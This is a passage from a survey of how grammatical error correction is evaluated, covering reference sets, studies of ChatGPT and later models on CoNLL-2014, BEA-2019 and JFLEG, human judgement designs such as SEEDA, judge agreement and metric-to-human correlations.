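JFLEG's references nevertheless change the text much more than those of NUCLE, the collection of student essays whose annotation scheme CoNLL-2014 follows. They alter 86% of the sentences, by 13 characters on average, compared with 38% and six characters in NUCLE. Part of this difference comes from the original texts, since JFLEG includes weaker writers.

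The choice of test set can reverse a ranking even with the same metric. On CoNLL-2014, a phrase-based translation system called AMU had an M2 score of 49.5 and a neural system from Cambridge had 39.9. On JFLEG, the Cambridge system scored 50.8 and AMU 43.2. AMU's developers had tuned it to M2, which probably helped it on the kind of reference M2 was designed for.

### The first studies of ChatGPT

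Researchers began trying ChatGPT on the standard tests soon after it appeared in late 2022. In *ChatGPT or Grammarly?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) typed 100 CoNLL-2014 sentences into the chatbot and asked it to correct the grammatical errors. They compared its output with that of the commercial tool Grammarly and the tagging system GECToR.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Missed errors | Wrong corrections | Over-corrections |
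|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | 71.2 | 38.4 | 60.8 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Grammarly | 67.3 | 51.1 | 63.3 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 51.2 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 3 | 3 | 30 |

The last three columns come from two annotators who checked 20 of the sentences. ChatGPT had the lowest F0.5 but missed far fewer errors than the other systems. Wu and colleagues ran Grammarly on the other systems' outputs. This raised GECToR's recall by 16.5 points and ChatGPT's by only 0.8, so Grammarly found little left to fix in ChatGPT's text.

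The 30 over-corrections are harder to interpret. The annotators counted every change beyond those in the reference, so the figure partly overlaps with the low precision. In one student's text, ChatGPT needlessly changed "chances" to "opportunities". It also changed "exercising is helpful for family potential disease" to say that exercise is "helpful in preventing potential family diseases", where the reference has "helpful for a potential family disease". The second change specifies how exercise helps, which the reference leaves vague, but both changes count as over-corrections under the annotators' definition.

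The term *over-correction* is more useful if it covers only changes that the stated goal didn't require. Swapping "chances" for "opportunities" is an over-correction whether the goal is a minimal correction or a fluent rewrite, but replacing "drag" with "compelled" is one only if the goal is a minimal correction. A change that gives the sentence a meaning the writer didn't intend is an error under both goals, and calling it an over-correction understates the problem.

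In *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test through OpenAI's API. Their prompt already included an instruction to keep the sentence structure unchanged as far as possible. In *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction*, Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023) tested another GPT-3.5 model and an early GPT-4, using a prompt they had chosen for its results on JFLEG. The table gives ChatGPT's best score on each test set.

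| System | Tested by | CoNLL-2014 (F0.5) | BEA-2019 (F0.5) | JFLEG (GLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | Fang and colleagues | 66.3 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| T5 large | Fang and colleagues | 66.8 | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| ChatGPT | Fang and colleagues | 53.2 | 38.4 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Coyne and colleagues | – | 49.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | Coyne and colleagues | – | 52.8 | 65.0 |

On BEA-2019, the general-purpose models score about 20 to 30 points lower than the specialised ones. On JFLEG, all three general-purpose models score slightly higher than T5, and higher than the 62.4 that a human correction gets when scored against the other three references. GPT-4's JFLEG score was a record at the time.

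Fang and colleagues then asked three postgraduate students to assess four systems' corrections of 150 CoNLL-2014 sentences, split equally among short, medium and long. At every length, the students rated ChatGPT the most fluent and found that it over-corrected the most and left the fewest errors. In long sentences, it stayed closer to minimal correction but missed more errors.

Coyne and colleagues had crowdworkers rate each version of 200 sentences, half from BEA-2019 and half from JFLEG, from 0 to 10, then converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale. On the BEA-2019 sentences, GPT-4 and an older specialised system had nearly the same F0.5, 38.0 and 39.1, but the crowdworkers rated GPT-4 at 0.79 and the older system at 0.57. They rated the human reference at 0.71.

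In one of these sentences, a learner recalled "a trip that I have recently been to and the place is Agra". The reference changed this to "recently been on and the place I visited was Agra", which earned an average of 3.66 out of 10. GPT-4 wrote "This reminds me of a recent trip I took to Agra" and received a 10. The crowdworkers' instructions stressed fluent, natural-sounding text as well as the original meaning, so their ratings show that GPT-4 was good at fluent rewriting, but not whether it was better than the reference at minimal correction.

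Fang and colleagues also provide a rough test of how much additional references help by scoring the systems against ten annotators' corrections, collected by Bryant and Ng, instead of the two official ones. ChatGPT's F0.5 rose by 18.5 points to 71.7, and T5's by 14.4 points to 81.2. The gap shrank from 13.6 points to 9.5, so some of ChatGPT's unmatched edits were wordings that another annotator would also have chosen. The rest of the gap could reflect a different goal, mistakes, or wordings that none of the ten annotators used.

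### Length limits and changed meanings in Chinese

Chinese spelling check is an extreme case of a test that accepts only small changes, because the corrected sentence must have the same number of characters as the original. Li and colleagues give the example 今天是重要的天, "today is an important day", in which the last character is the wrong word for "day". A language model is likely to replace it with 日子, which is correct but has two characters. The automatic scorer marks the whole sentence wrong because it is one character longer.

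Li and colleagues had people judge whether each output was free of typos, kept the meaning and made only necessary changes. The table shows the share of outputs that met each combination of these conditions, counting only test sentences whose references were sound. REALISE is an older model built for this task.

| Conditions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | REALISE |
|---|---|---|
| No typos, same meaning, only necessary changes | 54.1% | 89.9% |
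| No typos, only necessary changes | 60.1% | 90.8% |
| No typos, same meaning | 78.7% | 92.2% |
| No typos | 87.5% | 93.4% |

REALISE leads by about 36 points under the strictest standard, but by under 14 if needless changes don't count against the model. The model's main fault on these sentences was therefore changing too much, even though the prompt told it to change as little as possible and keep the length the same.

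In grammatical correction, changes of meaning were the bigger problem. On one test set, the judges found 66.4% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's sentences free of grammatical errors, compared with 40.3% for a Chinese version of GECToR. But only 57.1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's sentences matched the meaning of the references, compared with 85.7% for GECToR. Both conditions were met by 33.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's sentences and 35.3% of GECToR's. In one case, the source meant that all of a child's interests were related to the parents' interests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's fluent output meant that none were.

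### Whether a prompt can change the goal

Many prompts don't specify whether the model should make minimal corrections or rewrite for fluency. For minimal correction, Ryu and colleagues ask only for a correction and don't mention keeping changes small. For rewriting, they allow synonyms and restructured clauses and ask for wording noticeably different from a minimal correction.

Coyne and colleagues tried ten prompts on JFLEG and found that the wording mattered a great deal. GPT-4 got a GLEU score of 60.1 with the best prompt, which asked it to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and copy sentences that were already correct. With the worst prompt, "Make this sound more fluent", GPT-4 scored 24.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 31.4. Both scores are below the 38.2 that Napoles and colleagues report for leaving the sentences uncorrected. Fluent text scores well on JFLEG only if it stays fairly close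 to the original.

Adding examples to the prompt also helped the early models. In *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Grammatical Error Correction Based on Language Proficiency* (Zeng, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), four examples raised GPT-3.5's F0.5 from 18.9 to 32.3, still far below a fine-tuned T5 model's 55.4. Precision was lowest on advanced learners' writing, at 19.6%, compared with 36.4% for beginners. The references for the advanced texts contained about a third as many edits as those for the beginners' texts, but the model made four fifths as many edits that were not in the references, so it evidently kept rewriting when there was less to correct.

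Newer models follow such instructions better. Karpo and Chernodub compared a plain prompt with increasingly detailed ones. Telling models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development set by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of seven models, but made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6. Recall fell by 6 to 22 points. The table shows how further changes affected Gemini 3.1-Pro's scores on the test sets. The last row shows the fine-tuned Gemma 2 model by Staruch and colleagues. Recall figures marked "about" are calculated from precision and F0.5.

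| Model and prompt | BEA-2019 precision | BEA-2019 recall | BEA-2019 F0.5 | CoNLL-2014 F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, plain prompt | 53.3 | about 74 | 56.5 | 48.3 |
| Gemini, error types, examples and batches | 74.1 | 68.2 | 72.9 | 62.6 |
| Gemini, prompt tuned on development data | 82.3 | about 66 | 78.3 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 82.3 | about 67 | 78.7 | 68.9 |

Prompting thus nearly closes the gap on BEA-2019, but the prompt must do much more than ask for minimal edits. Karpo and Chernodub cite a 2026 result of 64.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that only stated the goal. With their tuned prompt, the slightly newer Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.6.

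The tuned Gemini prompt also gains some of its points by restricting what the model corrects. It lists what to fix and what to leave alone, omits open-ended word choice, and allows only a short list of punctuation changes. Karpo and Chernodub kept a change to the prompt only if it raised F0.5 on the development data, and they rejected most changes meant to catch more errors. This process discourages needless synonyms, but it can also discourage correcting badly chosen words.

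The models also edit more conservatively in larger batches. When Karpo and Chernodub raised the number of sentences per request from one to 120, the share of sentences that Gemini left unchanged rose from 33.8% to 50.5%. An automatic fluency score fell for all four models they examined most closely. They suggest that longer inputs leave the models less attention for stylistic changes, but they did not test this. Some of Gemini's 22-point gain on BEA-2019 may reflect a closer match with the annotators' habits rather than better corrections.

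Goto and colleagues control the amount of editing after the model has written its answers, by taking a vote among eight outputs on each edit. They chose the threshold for keeping an edit separately for each test set. On BEA-2019, the best threshold for three open models was between six and eight votes, and Qwen3-8B's F0.5 rose from 56.3 to 68.7. On JFLEG, the best threshold was between one and three votes, and Qwen's GLEU score rose only from 58.9 to 59.8. A strict vote removes the varied rewording that scoring against minimal references penalises, but much of that rewording is useful when the goal is fluent text.

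Fine-tuning can also teach a model the annotators' goal. Labib and colleagues examined disputed corrections from a fine-tuned model, so those corrections probably differed from the references mostly in wording. With a model given only a plain prompt, more of the disputes would be about how much to change.

### When the penalty for rewriting is justified

The case for minimal correction is strong for language learners. Changing "drag" to "dragged" shows the learner which ending was missing, while replacing it with "compelled" does not. A small correction also keeps the writer's voice and is easier for the writer to check. In 15 of the 100 sentences that Napoles and colleagues examined, the neural Cambridge system changed the meaning. One learner had written that an advertisement made them buy something unplanned, and the system returned "First, please let me buy something bad". The new sentence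 is fluent, so a learner with weak English might accept it.

Sakaguchi and colleagues accept that labelled corrections help students with particular errors. But they argue that learners ultimately want to write naturally, and that a system that corrects whole sentences should work like a proofreader. Someone who has to publish a text or send it to a client gains little from a version that is grammatical but still sounds foreign. Judges who saw minimal and fluent corrections side by side preferred the fluent ones.

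F0.5's penalty for edits that aren't in the references is partly justified when the user wants minimal corrections. But a teacher would object only mildly to a needless synonym, welcome a valid repair that the annotators didn't think of, and reject a changed meaning, while F0.5 treats all three alike. When the user wants publishable text, scoring against minimal references also penalises the changes the user asked for.

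### Phrases that fall between the two goals

It is sometimes unclear whether a change is a minimal correction or a fluent rewrite. One learner wrote, "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance". A minimal correction changes only "shorten" to "shortened". Sakaguchi and colleagues suggest "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us" as the fluent version. But "scope" is arguably the wrong word, not just an awkward one, and many annotation schemes treat wrong words as errors. Whether "perspective" is an over-correction then depends on how the evaluator defines an error, which an instruction to make minimal changes doesn't specify.

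Another of their examples is "Firstly, someone having any kind of disease belongs to his or her privacy". They class it as grammatical but not fluent, so a strict minimal correction would leave it unchanged. A teacher would probably still correct it, because its literal meaning is that a person, not the illness, is part of someone's privacy. Even just making the writer's meaning clear requires rewording the sentence.

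Minimal correction also requires some changes that fluent rewriting may not. "I don't like this book, it's really boring" sounds natural, but formal written English doesn't allow a comma alone to join two complete sentences. Karpo and Chernodub's tuned prompts for GPT and Claude have special rules for this error.

In other sentences, the writer's meaning is missing or garbled. One learner's sentence in the study by Coyne and colleagues was "If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately". The reference correction left it unchanged. GPT-3.5 completed it with "will be cancelled", and GPT-4 with "will be shown". Crowdworkers gave the first 9.66 out of 10 and the second 4. Nothing in the sentence shows which verb the writer intended, so a correction tool should mark the gap and ask the writer.

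Another learner argued that driving is more convenient because "you carry on more things in your own car than travelling by car". The reference correction fixed the grammar but still compared cars with cars. GPT-4 changed the last words to "when traveling by public transportation", which is almost certainly what the learner meant. The crowdworkers gave GPT-4's version a 9 and the reference a 4. Coyne and colleagues still list GPT-4's change as over-editing, because public transport is not in the source.

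## What human judges are asked and what they find

Human judgments of a correction depend partly on the question. Researchers have asked people to rank whole sentences, mark individual edits, and rate several qualities separately. The crowdworkers who gave GPT-4's "public transportation" a 9 might have scored it lower if Coyne and colleagues had asked them to look for unnecessary changes.

### Ranking, marking and rating

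In a ranking study, a judge sees a source with several corrections of it and orders them from best to worst, usually with ties allowed. Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian (2015) used this design in *Human Evaluation of Grammatical Error Correction Systems* to compare the systems that entered CoNLL-2014. Their eight judges, all native speakers with a background in linguistics, saw up to five versions at a time, with the changes highlighted, and the sentences before and after the source. They saw no reference and decided for themselves what made one version better than another. Judges can credit any good wording this way, but their rankings don't record why a version won.

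Judging whether each edit is valid gives more detail, because developers can see which kinds of change go wrong. To credit a system for what it fixed and penalise it for what it missed, the judge must also list the errors in the source. The task is harder when edits depend on each other. If a system deletes "law's" in one place and inserts "of the law" in another, neither change is valid without the other. Under Zhan and colleagues' criteria, the judge assumes that all the text outside an edit is correct. This makes each decision simpler but prevents the judge from considering how the edits work together.

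The third design has judges rate grammaticality, fluency and meaning on separate scales. A system that produces grammatical, fluent sentences but changes the writer's meaning then gets two high ratings and a low one. But the scales can overlap. In *DSGram*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.89 between grammaticality and fluency in an earlier dataset of such ratings. They merged the two into one criterion and added another for whether a system had changed too much.

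### How pairwise choices become a ranking of systems

A ranking of five versions contains ten pairs. For each pair, the researchers record which version ranked higher or that the two tied. They ignore how far apart the two ranked, so a difference of four places counts the same as a difference of one.

Expected Wins is the simplest way to combine the pairwise comparisons. If system A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, excluding ties, and beats C in 80%, its score is the average, 0.70. This is the chance that A beats an opponent picked at random.

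TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live, treats each comparison as a game. It keeps an estimate of each system's ability and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's. The change is large if the result was unexpected or the estimates are still uncertain, and it shrinks as consistent results accumulate. TrueSkill ranks the systems by their final ability estimates.

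To see how far a ranking depends on chance, Grundkiewicz and colleagues drew a new sample from the recorded pairs 1,000 times and ranked the systems each time. For each system, they discarded the 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks, which left a range such as third to fifth. When two systems' ranges overlap, it is uncertain which system is better.

The 2015 judges ranked AMU first, although it had come third by M2. Cambridge, the official winner by M2, came third in the judges' ranking by Expected Wins and second by TrueSkill. The UFC system made hardly any changes and found less than 2% of the reference edits. It came tenth by M2 but sixth by Expected Wins, while two systems that changed much more ranked below the uncorrected text.

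Such a ranking is an average over many sentences, so it is a weak guide to any one of them. Grundkiewicz and colleagues built rankings from 99% of the judgements and used them to predict the rest. In pairs without a tie, the judges preferred the higher-ranked system's version only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores are also relative, so they show which systems the judges preferred but not whether even the best one was good enough to use.

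### SEEDA

Correction systems have changed greatly since 2014, so Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, collected new judgements on the same essays. Their dataset, SEEDA, covers 15 versions of the text: the uncorrected source, 11 outputs from neural correction systems published between 2019 and 2023, one output from GPT-3.5, and the experts' fluent and minimal corrections from the study by Sakaguchi and colleagues.

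Three native speakers of English each produced 200 rankings of up to five whole sentences and also judged versions edit by edit. In the edit task, each judge first marked the errors in the source and decided, for each edit that ERRANT had extracted, whether they would make that change to improve the sentence. Then they marked which edits had fixed the errors they had found. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated precision, recall and F0.5 from these marks and ranked the versions by the result. They used the usual formula but replaced the references with the judge's decisions, so a valid edit earns credit even if no annotator thought of it beforehand.

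As in 2015, the researchers favoured sentences for which the systems had produced many different outputs, because identical outputs give judges nothing to compare. The sample is therefore not random, and SEEDA contains fewer easy sentences than the full test set.

The table shows the TrueSkill ranks from both tasks, with the scores in brackets. A score of zero is about the middle of the field. The last column gives the ranks that Ryu and colleagues obtained with ERRANT's ordinary F0.5, leaving out the uncorrected text.

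| Version | Judged as sentences | Judged by edits | ERRANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent human corrections | 1 (0.99) | 1 (0.68) | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 (0.74) | 2 (0.58) | 12 |
| T5 | 3 (0.18) | 4 (0.10) | 6 |
| TransGEC | 4 (0.18) | 3 (0.17) | 5 |
| Minimal human corrections | 5 (0.07) | 5 (0.08) | 13 |
| BERT-fuse | 6 (0.02) | 7 (0.06) | 3 |
| Riken-Tohoku | 7 (0.00) | 6 (0.07) | 1 |
| PIE | 8 (−0.03) | 9 (−0.08) | 8 |
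| LM-Critic | 9 (−0.16) | 11 (−0.10) | 9 |
| TemplateGEC | 10 (−0.17) | 13 (−0.21) | 10 |
| GECToR-BERT | 11 (−0.18) | 10 (−0.09) | 7 |
| UEDIN-MS | 12 (−0.18) | 8 (−0.08) | 2 |
| GECToR ensemble | 13 (−0.23) | 12 (−0.15) | 4 |
| BART | 14 (−0.30) | 14 (−0.23) | 11 |
| Uncorrected text | 15 (−0.99) | 15 (−0.80) | – |

The judges ranked fluent human corrections first and GPT-3.5 second in both tasks, well ahead of everything else. ERRANT ranks the fluent human corrections last and GPT-3.5 third from last. The M2 scores that Xie and colleagues report are similarly low, at 47.5 for the fluent human corrections and 53.5 for GPT-3.5, compared with 68.1 for TransGEC. Minimal human corrections have an M2 score of 60.1, well above GPT-3.5, so ERRANT and M2 rank them differently.

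Fluent rewrites won both when people ranked whole sentences and when they examined each change. The second result may be surprising, but it was probably due to the question in the edit task. The judges decided whether a change would improve the source, not whether the source needed it, so a helpful change of style could count as valid. Neither task penalised a system merely for changing more than grammar required.

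Kobayashi and colleagues note that GPT-3.5, T5 and TransGEC all rank above the minimal human corrections, and suggest that such systems may correct text better than people can. The comparison is unfair to the experts, who were told to change as little as possible, while the judges weren't told to value restraint. Experts who were free to rewrite ranked first. The only large language model in SEEDA dates from 2022, so the ranking can't show where the judges would place current models.

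### Good edits, wrong sentence

Judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same output in the two tasks. One student, writing about a hereditary disease, asked whether patients should tell their families. The table omits "from this disease" from the middle of the student's sentence because those words are the same in every version.

| Version | Beginning | End | Rank by edits | Rank as a sentence |
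|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Do one who suffered | keep it a secret of infrom their relatives? | – | – |
| Output A | Should someone who suffered | keep it a secret or inform their relatives? | 1 | 1 |
| Output B | Does someone who suffers | keep it a secret from their relatives? | 1 | 5 |

Each edit in output B looks reasonable by itself. "Does" agrees with its subject, "suffers" matches the tense, and "a secret from" is normal English. But the student's "of infrom" was almost certainly a misspelling of "or inform". Output B drops the choice between keeping the secret and telling the family, and turns a question about what patients ought to do into one about what they do. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that a sentence whose edits are all valid can still be unnatural in its context. The change of meaning seems at least as serious here, and the judge noticed the problem only when ranking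 whole sentences.

Such cases are common. When Kobayashi and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts from the two tasks, the agreement was only 0.36 on the kappa scale, but the resulting rankings of systems agreed at 0.83. An evaluator can therefore use either task to find out which system is better, but the two may lead to different verdicts on whether a particular correction is good.

### GPT-3's Swedish sentences

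In Östling and colleagues' study of Swedish learners' texts, an annotator edited the outputs and also rated each one separately for grammaticality, fluency and meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The sample had 192 sentences, 64 from each of three proficiency levels. Each sentence had five corrected versions, for a total of 960 rated outputs. The rule-based system Granska, a neural translation system and GPT-3 each produced one version. Two native speakers wrote the others. One rewrote for fluency while staying close to the text, and the other could change as much as necessary.

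| Version | Grammaticality | Fluency | Meaning | Sentences with a moderate or substantial change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granska | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 24 |
| Neural translation | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 32 |
| GPT-3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 28 |
| Human, close to the text | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Human, free | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5 |

GPT-3 comes within 0.2 points of the human versions on grammaticality and fluency, but its rating for meaning is no better than the older systems'. It changed the meaning noticeably in 28 sentences, or about one in seven. On texts by intermediate learners, which contain the most errors, its rating for meaning drops to 3.1, compared with 3.9 for the closer human version.

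A reader who saw only the average of GPT-3's three ratings would miss its main fault, which was that it sometimes misrepresented the writer. That average is about 3.6, clearly above Granska's 3.1 and not far below the human versions' 3.8 or 3.9, so the reader would conclude that GPT-3 was slightly worse than a person in general.

Extensive rewriting does not seem to cause the changes in meaning, because a person who understands a sentence can apparently rewrite it freely without distorting it. The native speaker who was allowed to change anything noticeably altered the meaning of only five sentences, almost the same number as the one who stayed close to the text.

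However, the comparison favours the human versions. Östling and colleagues found that 8 of the 28 sentences whose meaning GPT-3 noticeably changed were impossible to interpret without context that the model had not seen. Both native speakers started from a minimal correction by someone who had read the full text, and the annotator used the same correction to check the meaning. Without those eight sentences, GPT-3 still has 20 noticeable changes of meaning, five times as many as the closer human version. The model dates from 2022, and current models may well do better.

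### How far judges agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has this formula:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of pairs on which the judges give the same verdict, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. In SEEDA's sentence rankings, about 15% of the verdicts were ties, so each version of a pair would win about 43% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.15² + 0.43² + 0.43², or about 0.39. If two judges agree on 64% of the pairs, their kappa is (0.64 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 0.41.

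The table gives SEEDA's kappa values. The percentages are rough estimates, worked back from kappa and the number of ties.

| Comparison | Kappa | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, by edits | 0.28 | 52% |
| Two judges, whole sentences | 0.41 | 64% |
| The same judge repeating the edit task | 0.61 | 74% |
| The same judge repeating the sentence task | 0.71 | 82% |
| The same judge, edits compared with sentences | 0.36 | 58% |

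The judges in the 2015 study agreed less, with agreement of 0.29 with one another and 0.46 with their own earlier rankings. The systems they judged made few changes, so the versions were often hard to tell apart.

SEEDA's judges were fairly consistent when they repeated a task, so carelessness explains only part of their disagreement. Some of it is about whether a difference is worth noticing. One judge declared a tie in 29% of the sentence comparisons and another in only 2%. Two such judges will often give different verdicts on close cases even if they never prefer opposite versions.

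Judges agree less about edits, even though judging edits looks like the more precise task, because it requires many small decisions and one of them can reverse a ranking. Suppose a source has two errors. Version A fixes one and changes nothing else, which gives it an F0.5 of 0.83. Version B fixes both with two edits and scores 1. If a second judge rejects one of B's edits and considers that error unfixed, B's score falls to 0.5 and A ranks higher.

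Professionals disagree about the details of edits too. For *METC* (2026), which presents a program for labelling errors by type, twelve professional annotators checked whether each edit had the right boundaries and the right label. Two annotators agreed on the quality of a label in 65% of cases in English and 64% in German. In English, annotators also marked 19% of their assignments as impossible to annotate.

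Other studies report much higher agreement. Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, had language teachers assess several models' corrections of twenty sentences based on students' errors. The teachers agreed on more than 90% of their judgements before any discussion. They had reference corrections to compare with, and for the fifteen sentences that tested grammar, they checked 39 known errors one at a time. That is a much narrower question than which of five sentences is best. (The figure is also a plain percentage, which makes no allowance for chance.)

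Two people settled the disputed corrections for Labib and colleagues, and their kappa of 0.975 is harder to explain. They judged cases on which two language models had disagreed, which should have been among the hardest. The two people may have shared the same conventions, and they could call a close case a tie. Still, agreement this high is so unusual in this field that it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere.

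Practice and discussion help judges agree. In the Swedish study, two annotators rated ten sentences, discussed their differences and then rated ten more. Their agreement, measured with a form of kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, rose from 0.51 to 0.71 on meaning and from 0.45 to 0.84 on grammaticality. One of them then rated all 960 outputs alone, so the ratings should be consistent, but they reflect one person's standards.

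### Whether judges favour fluent sentences

A preference for fluent text is a bias when judges choose a smooth sentence over a faithful one without noticing or caring that the smooth one changes the writer's meaning. If the meaning is intact and nobody asked for a minimal correction, preferring the more fluent text is not a bias.

Fluency seems to dominate overall judgements. In 2020, Yoshimura and colleagues built a metric from separate scores for grammaticality, fluency and meaning, and weighted them to match human judgements as closely as possible. According to Östling and colleagues, fluency ended up with 98% of the weight. They reasonably object that the systems in that experiment made cautious edits that seldom changed the meaning. If nearly all the versions were faithful, the judges would have had to choose on other grounds.

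Ryu and colleagues found a similar hint for newer systems when they had three language models compare pairs of corrections from SEEDA. In 81% of the pairs, people had preferred the version that most of the models found more fluent. They had preferred the version that most of the models found more faithful in only 49%, about what chance would produce. This suggests that SEEDA's judges paid more attention to fluency than to faithfulness. But the models had to name a more faithful version even when both kept the meaning, so many of their choices may have been arbitrary. Language models may also be poor judges of faithfulness.

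Ryu and colleagues also showed 100 pairs of corrections to four new annotators. In pairs where only one version was a rewrite and at least three annotators agreed, they preferred the rewrite 83% of the time, but the reported percentages imply that there were only twelve such pairs. The annotators didn't agree much on most of the material. Any two of them gave the same answer on 50% of the pairs where the language models had been unanimous, and on 42% of those where the models had disagreed.

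Some instructions tell judges to prefer fluent corrections. For *Introducing OmniGEC* (2025), fifteen native speakers of Ukrainian, most of them linguistics students, graded corrections from 1 to 5. A text that followed the rules of Ukrainian orthography got a 4, and one that was also more fluent got a 5, so a perfect minimal correction can't get a 5. This scale is reasonable if the aim is fluent text, but the grades aren't evidence that people prefer fluent corrections.

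In the "secret" example, the judge ranking whole sentences put the fluent but unfaithful version last, which counts against a simple bias towards fluency. The Swedish annotator also recognised GPT-3's changes of meaning when the task included a separate rating for them. People can evidently detect such changes if they look for them, especially when they have the context or a trusted correction. None of these studies tested for the bias directly by giving judges fluent corrections with deliberate changes of meaning and comparing their overall rankings with their separate ratings for meaning.

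### Teachers, learners and other readers

Most of the judges in these studies were native speakers, linguists or crowdworkers, whereas many users of correction tools are learners and their teachers. None of the studies had teachers or learners judge the same corrections as native speakers outside those groups, so the evidence on whether their judgments differ is indirect.

Teachers may look for problems that other readers miss. Five of the twenty sentences in the study by Šekrst and Kovačić contained no grammatical error, but their wording did not suit a course in English for biotechnology students. For instance, students had written "heart and blood vessel diseases" where specialists say "cardiovascular diseases". A reader unfamiliar with the field might consider the change needless, but the teachers counted it as necessary.

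Teachers also have reasons to value corrections that readers find less pleasant. *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (2024) suggests that people may prefer to read language models' fluent corrections, while minimal ones may help learners more. Testing this would require following learners over time to see how they respond to each kind of feedback. Ratings of the corrected sentences, even from teachers, wouldn't be enough because they measure the quality of the text and not what the writer learns.

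Learners know what they meant by their own sentences, but they may not notice when a fluent correction says something else. If learners explained in their first language what they meant, a fluent judge could check the correction against that explanation.

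## How agreement between a metric and human judges is measured

Once people have judged the outputs of several systems, researchers can check whether a metric gives similar results. They call this *meta-evaluation* and do it at two levels. At the system level, each system has one overall score from the metric and one from the judges, and researchers check whether the two sets of scores correlate. At the sentence level, they compare two corrections of the same source and check whether the metric gives a higher score to the one the judges prefer.

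### Agreement about systems and about sentences

At the system level, researchers use two correlation coefficients. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. If H is a system's human score, M is its metric score, and H̄ and M̄ are the averages over all systems, then:

r = Σ(H − H̄)(M − M̄) / √(Σ(H − H̄)² × Σ(M − M̄)²)

Spearman's *ρ* compares only the ranks. If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks, *n* is the number of systems and there are no ties, then:

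ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Both coefficients run from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means that the metric's scores are of little use for predicting the judges' scores, and a negative value means that the metric tends to give higher scores to the systems that the judges rate lower.

At the sentence level, *pairwise accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which the metric prefers the same correction as the judge. *Kendall's τ* is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by their sum. Without ties, τ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and a τ of 0.

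The two levels can give very different results. In this invented example, each cell contains a human rating out of 10, followed by a metric's score out of 100.

| System | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 50 | 8 / 45 | 7 / 100 | 8 / 65 |
| B | 8 / 55 | 7 / 40 | 6 / 70 | 7 / 55 |
| C | 7 / 60 | 6 / 55 | 5 / 20 | 6 / 45 |
| D (fluent) | 10 / 20 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 15 |

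Without system D, the metric's averages correlate perfectly with the judges', and *r* and ρ are both 1. But in the nine comparisons between corrections of the same sentence, the metric gives the higher score to the correction the judges preferred only four times, so its accuracy is 44% and τ is −0.11. The averages still agree because the metric happens to match the judges on sentence 3, where its scores are furthest apart. This metric could help someone choose between the three systems, but not between two corrections of the same sentence.

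System D rewrites each sentence fluently. The judges like its output best, but the metric gives it the lowest scores. Adding System D changes *r* from 1 to −0.63 and ρ from 1 to −0.2, although the metric still ranks the other three systems in the same order as the judges do.

### The first human rankings

Two groups published human rankings of the CoNLL-2014 systems in 2015. Grundkiewicz and colleagues compared several metrics with their eight judges' ranking of 12 systems and the uncorrected text. For M2 with the usual F0.5, ρ was 0.69 and *r* was 0.63. For the machine translation metrics BLEU and METEOR, ρ was negative, at −0.35 and −0.37.

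They also varied β, which sets the balance between precision and recall. The correlation was highest (ρ = 0.76) at β = 0.18. At that setting, an unmatched edit counts about 31 times as heavily as a missed one, compared with four times in F0.5. But they found this value by trying many on the same 13 versions, so it may not suit other systems.

These correlations look modest, but the judges did not agree perfectly either. Grundkiewicz and colleagues compared each judge's ranking with one based on the other seven judges. The average ρ was 0.72, which they suggest treating as an upper limit for metrics. The limit isn't strict, because one judge's ranking contains more chance variation than a ranking based on all eight. M2 with the best β exceeded it.

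Napoles and colleagues had three native speakers rank the same systems' outputs, this time showing them a reference. M2's correlation was much lower, with *r* at 0.36 and ρ at 0.43. Their own metric, GLEU, reached 0.54 and 0.56. Those scores came from the better of two settings, and the other gave an *r* of 0.20. Since they compared the settings on the same human ranking, GLEU's lead may be partly due to tuning.

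The same metric thus had an *r* of 0.63 in one study and 0.36 in the other, on the same systems' outputs. The studies used different judges, different instructions and different ways of turning comparisons into a ranking. A correlation therefore depends on the systems and judges as well as the metric. According to Zhan and colleagues, later researchers questioned many of the conclusions drawn from the 2015 rankings. Chollampatt and Ng, for example, tested whether the differences between metrics were statistically significant and found no clear winner between M2 and GLEU.

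### Near-perfect correlations in Czech

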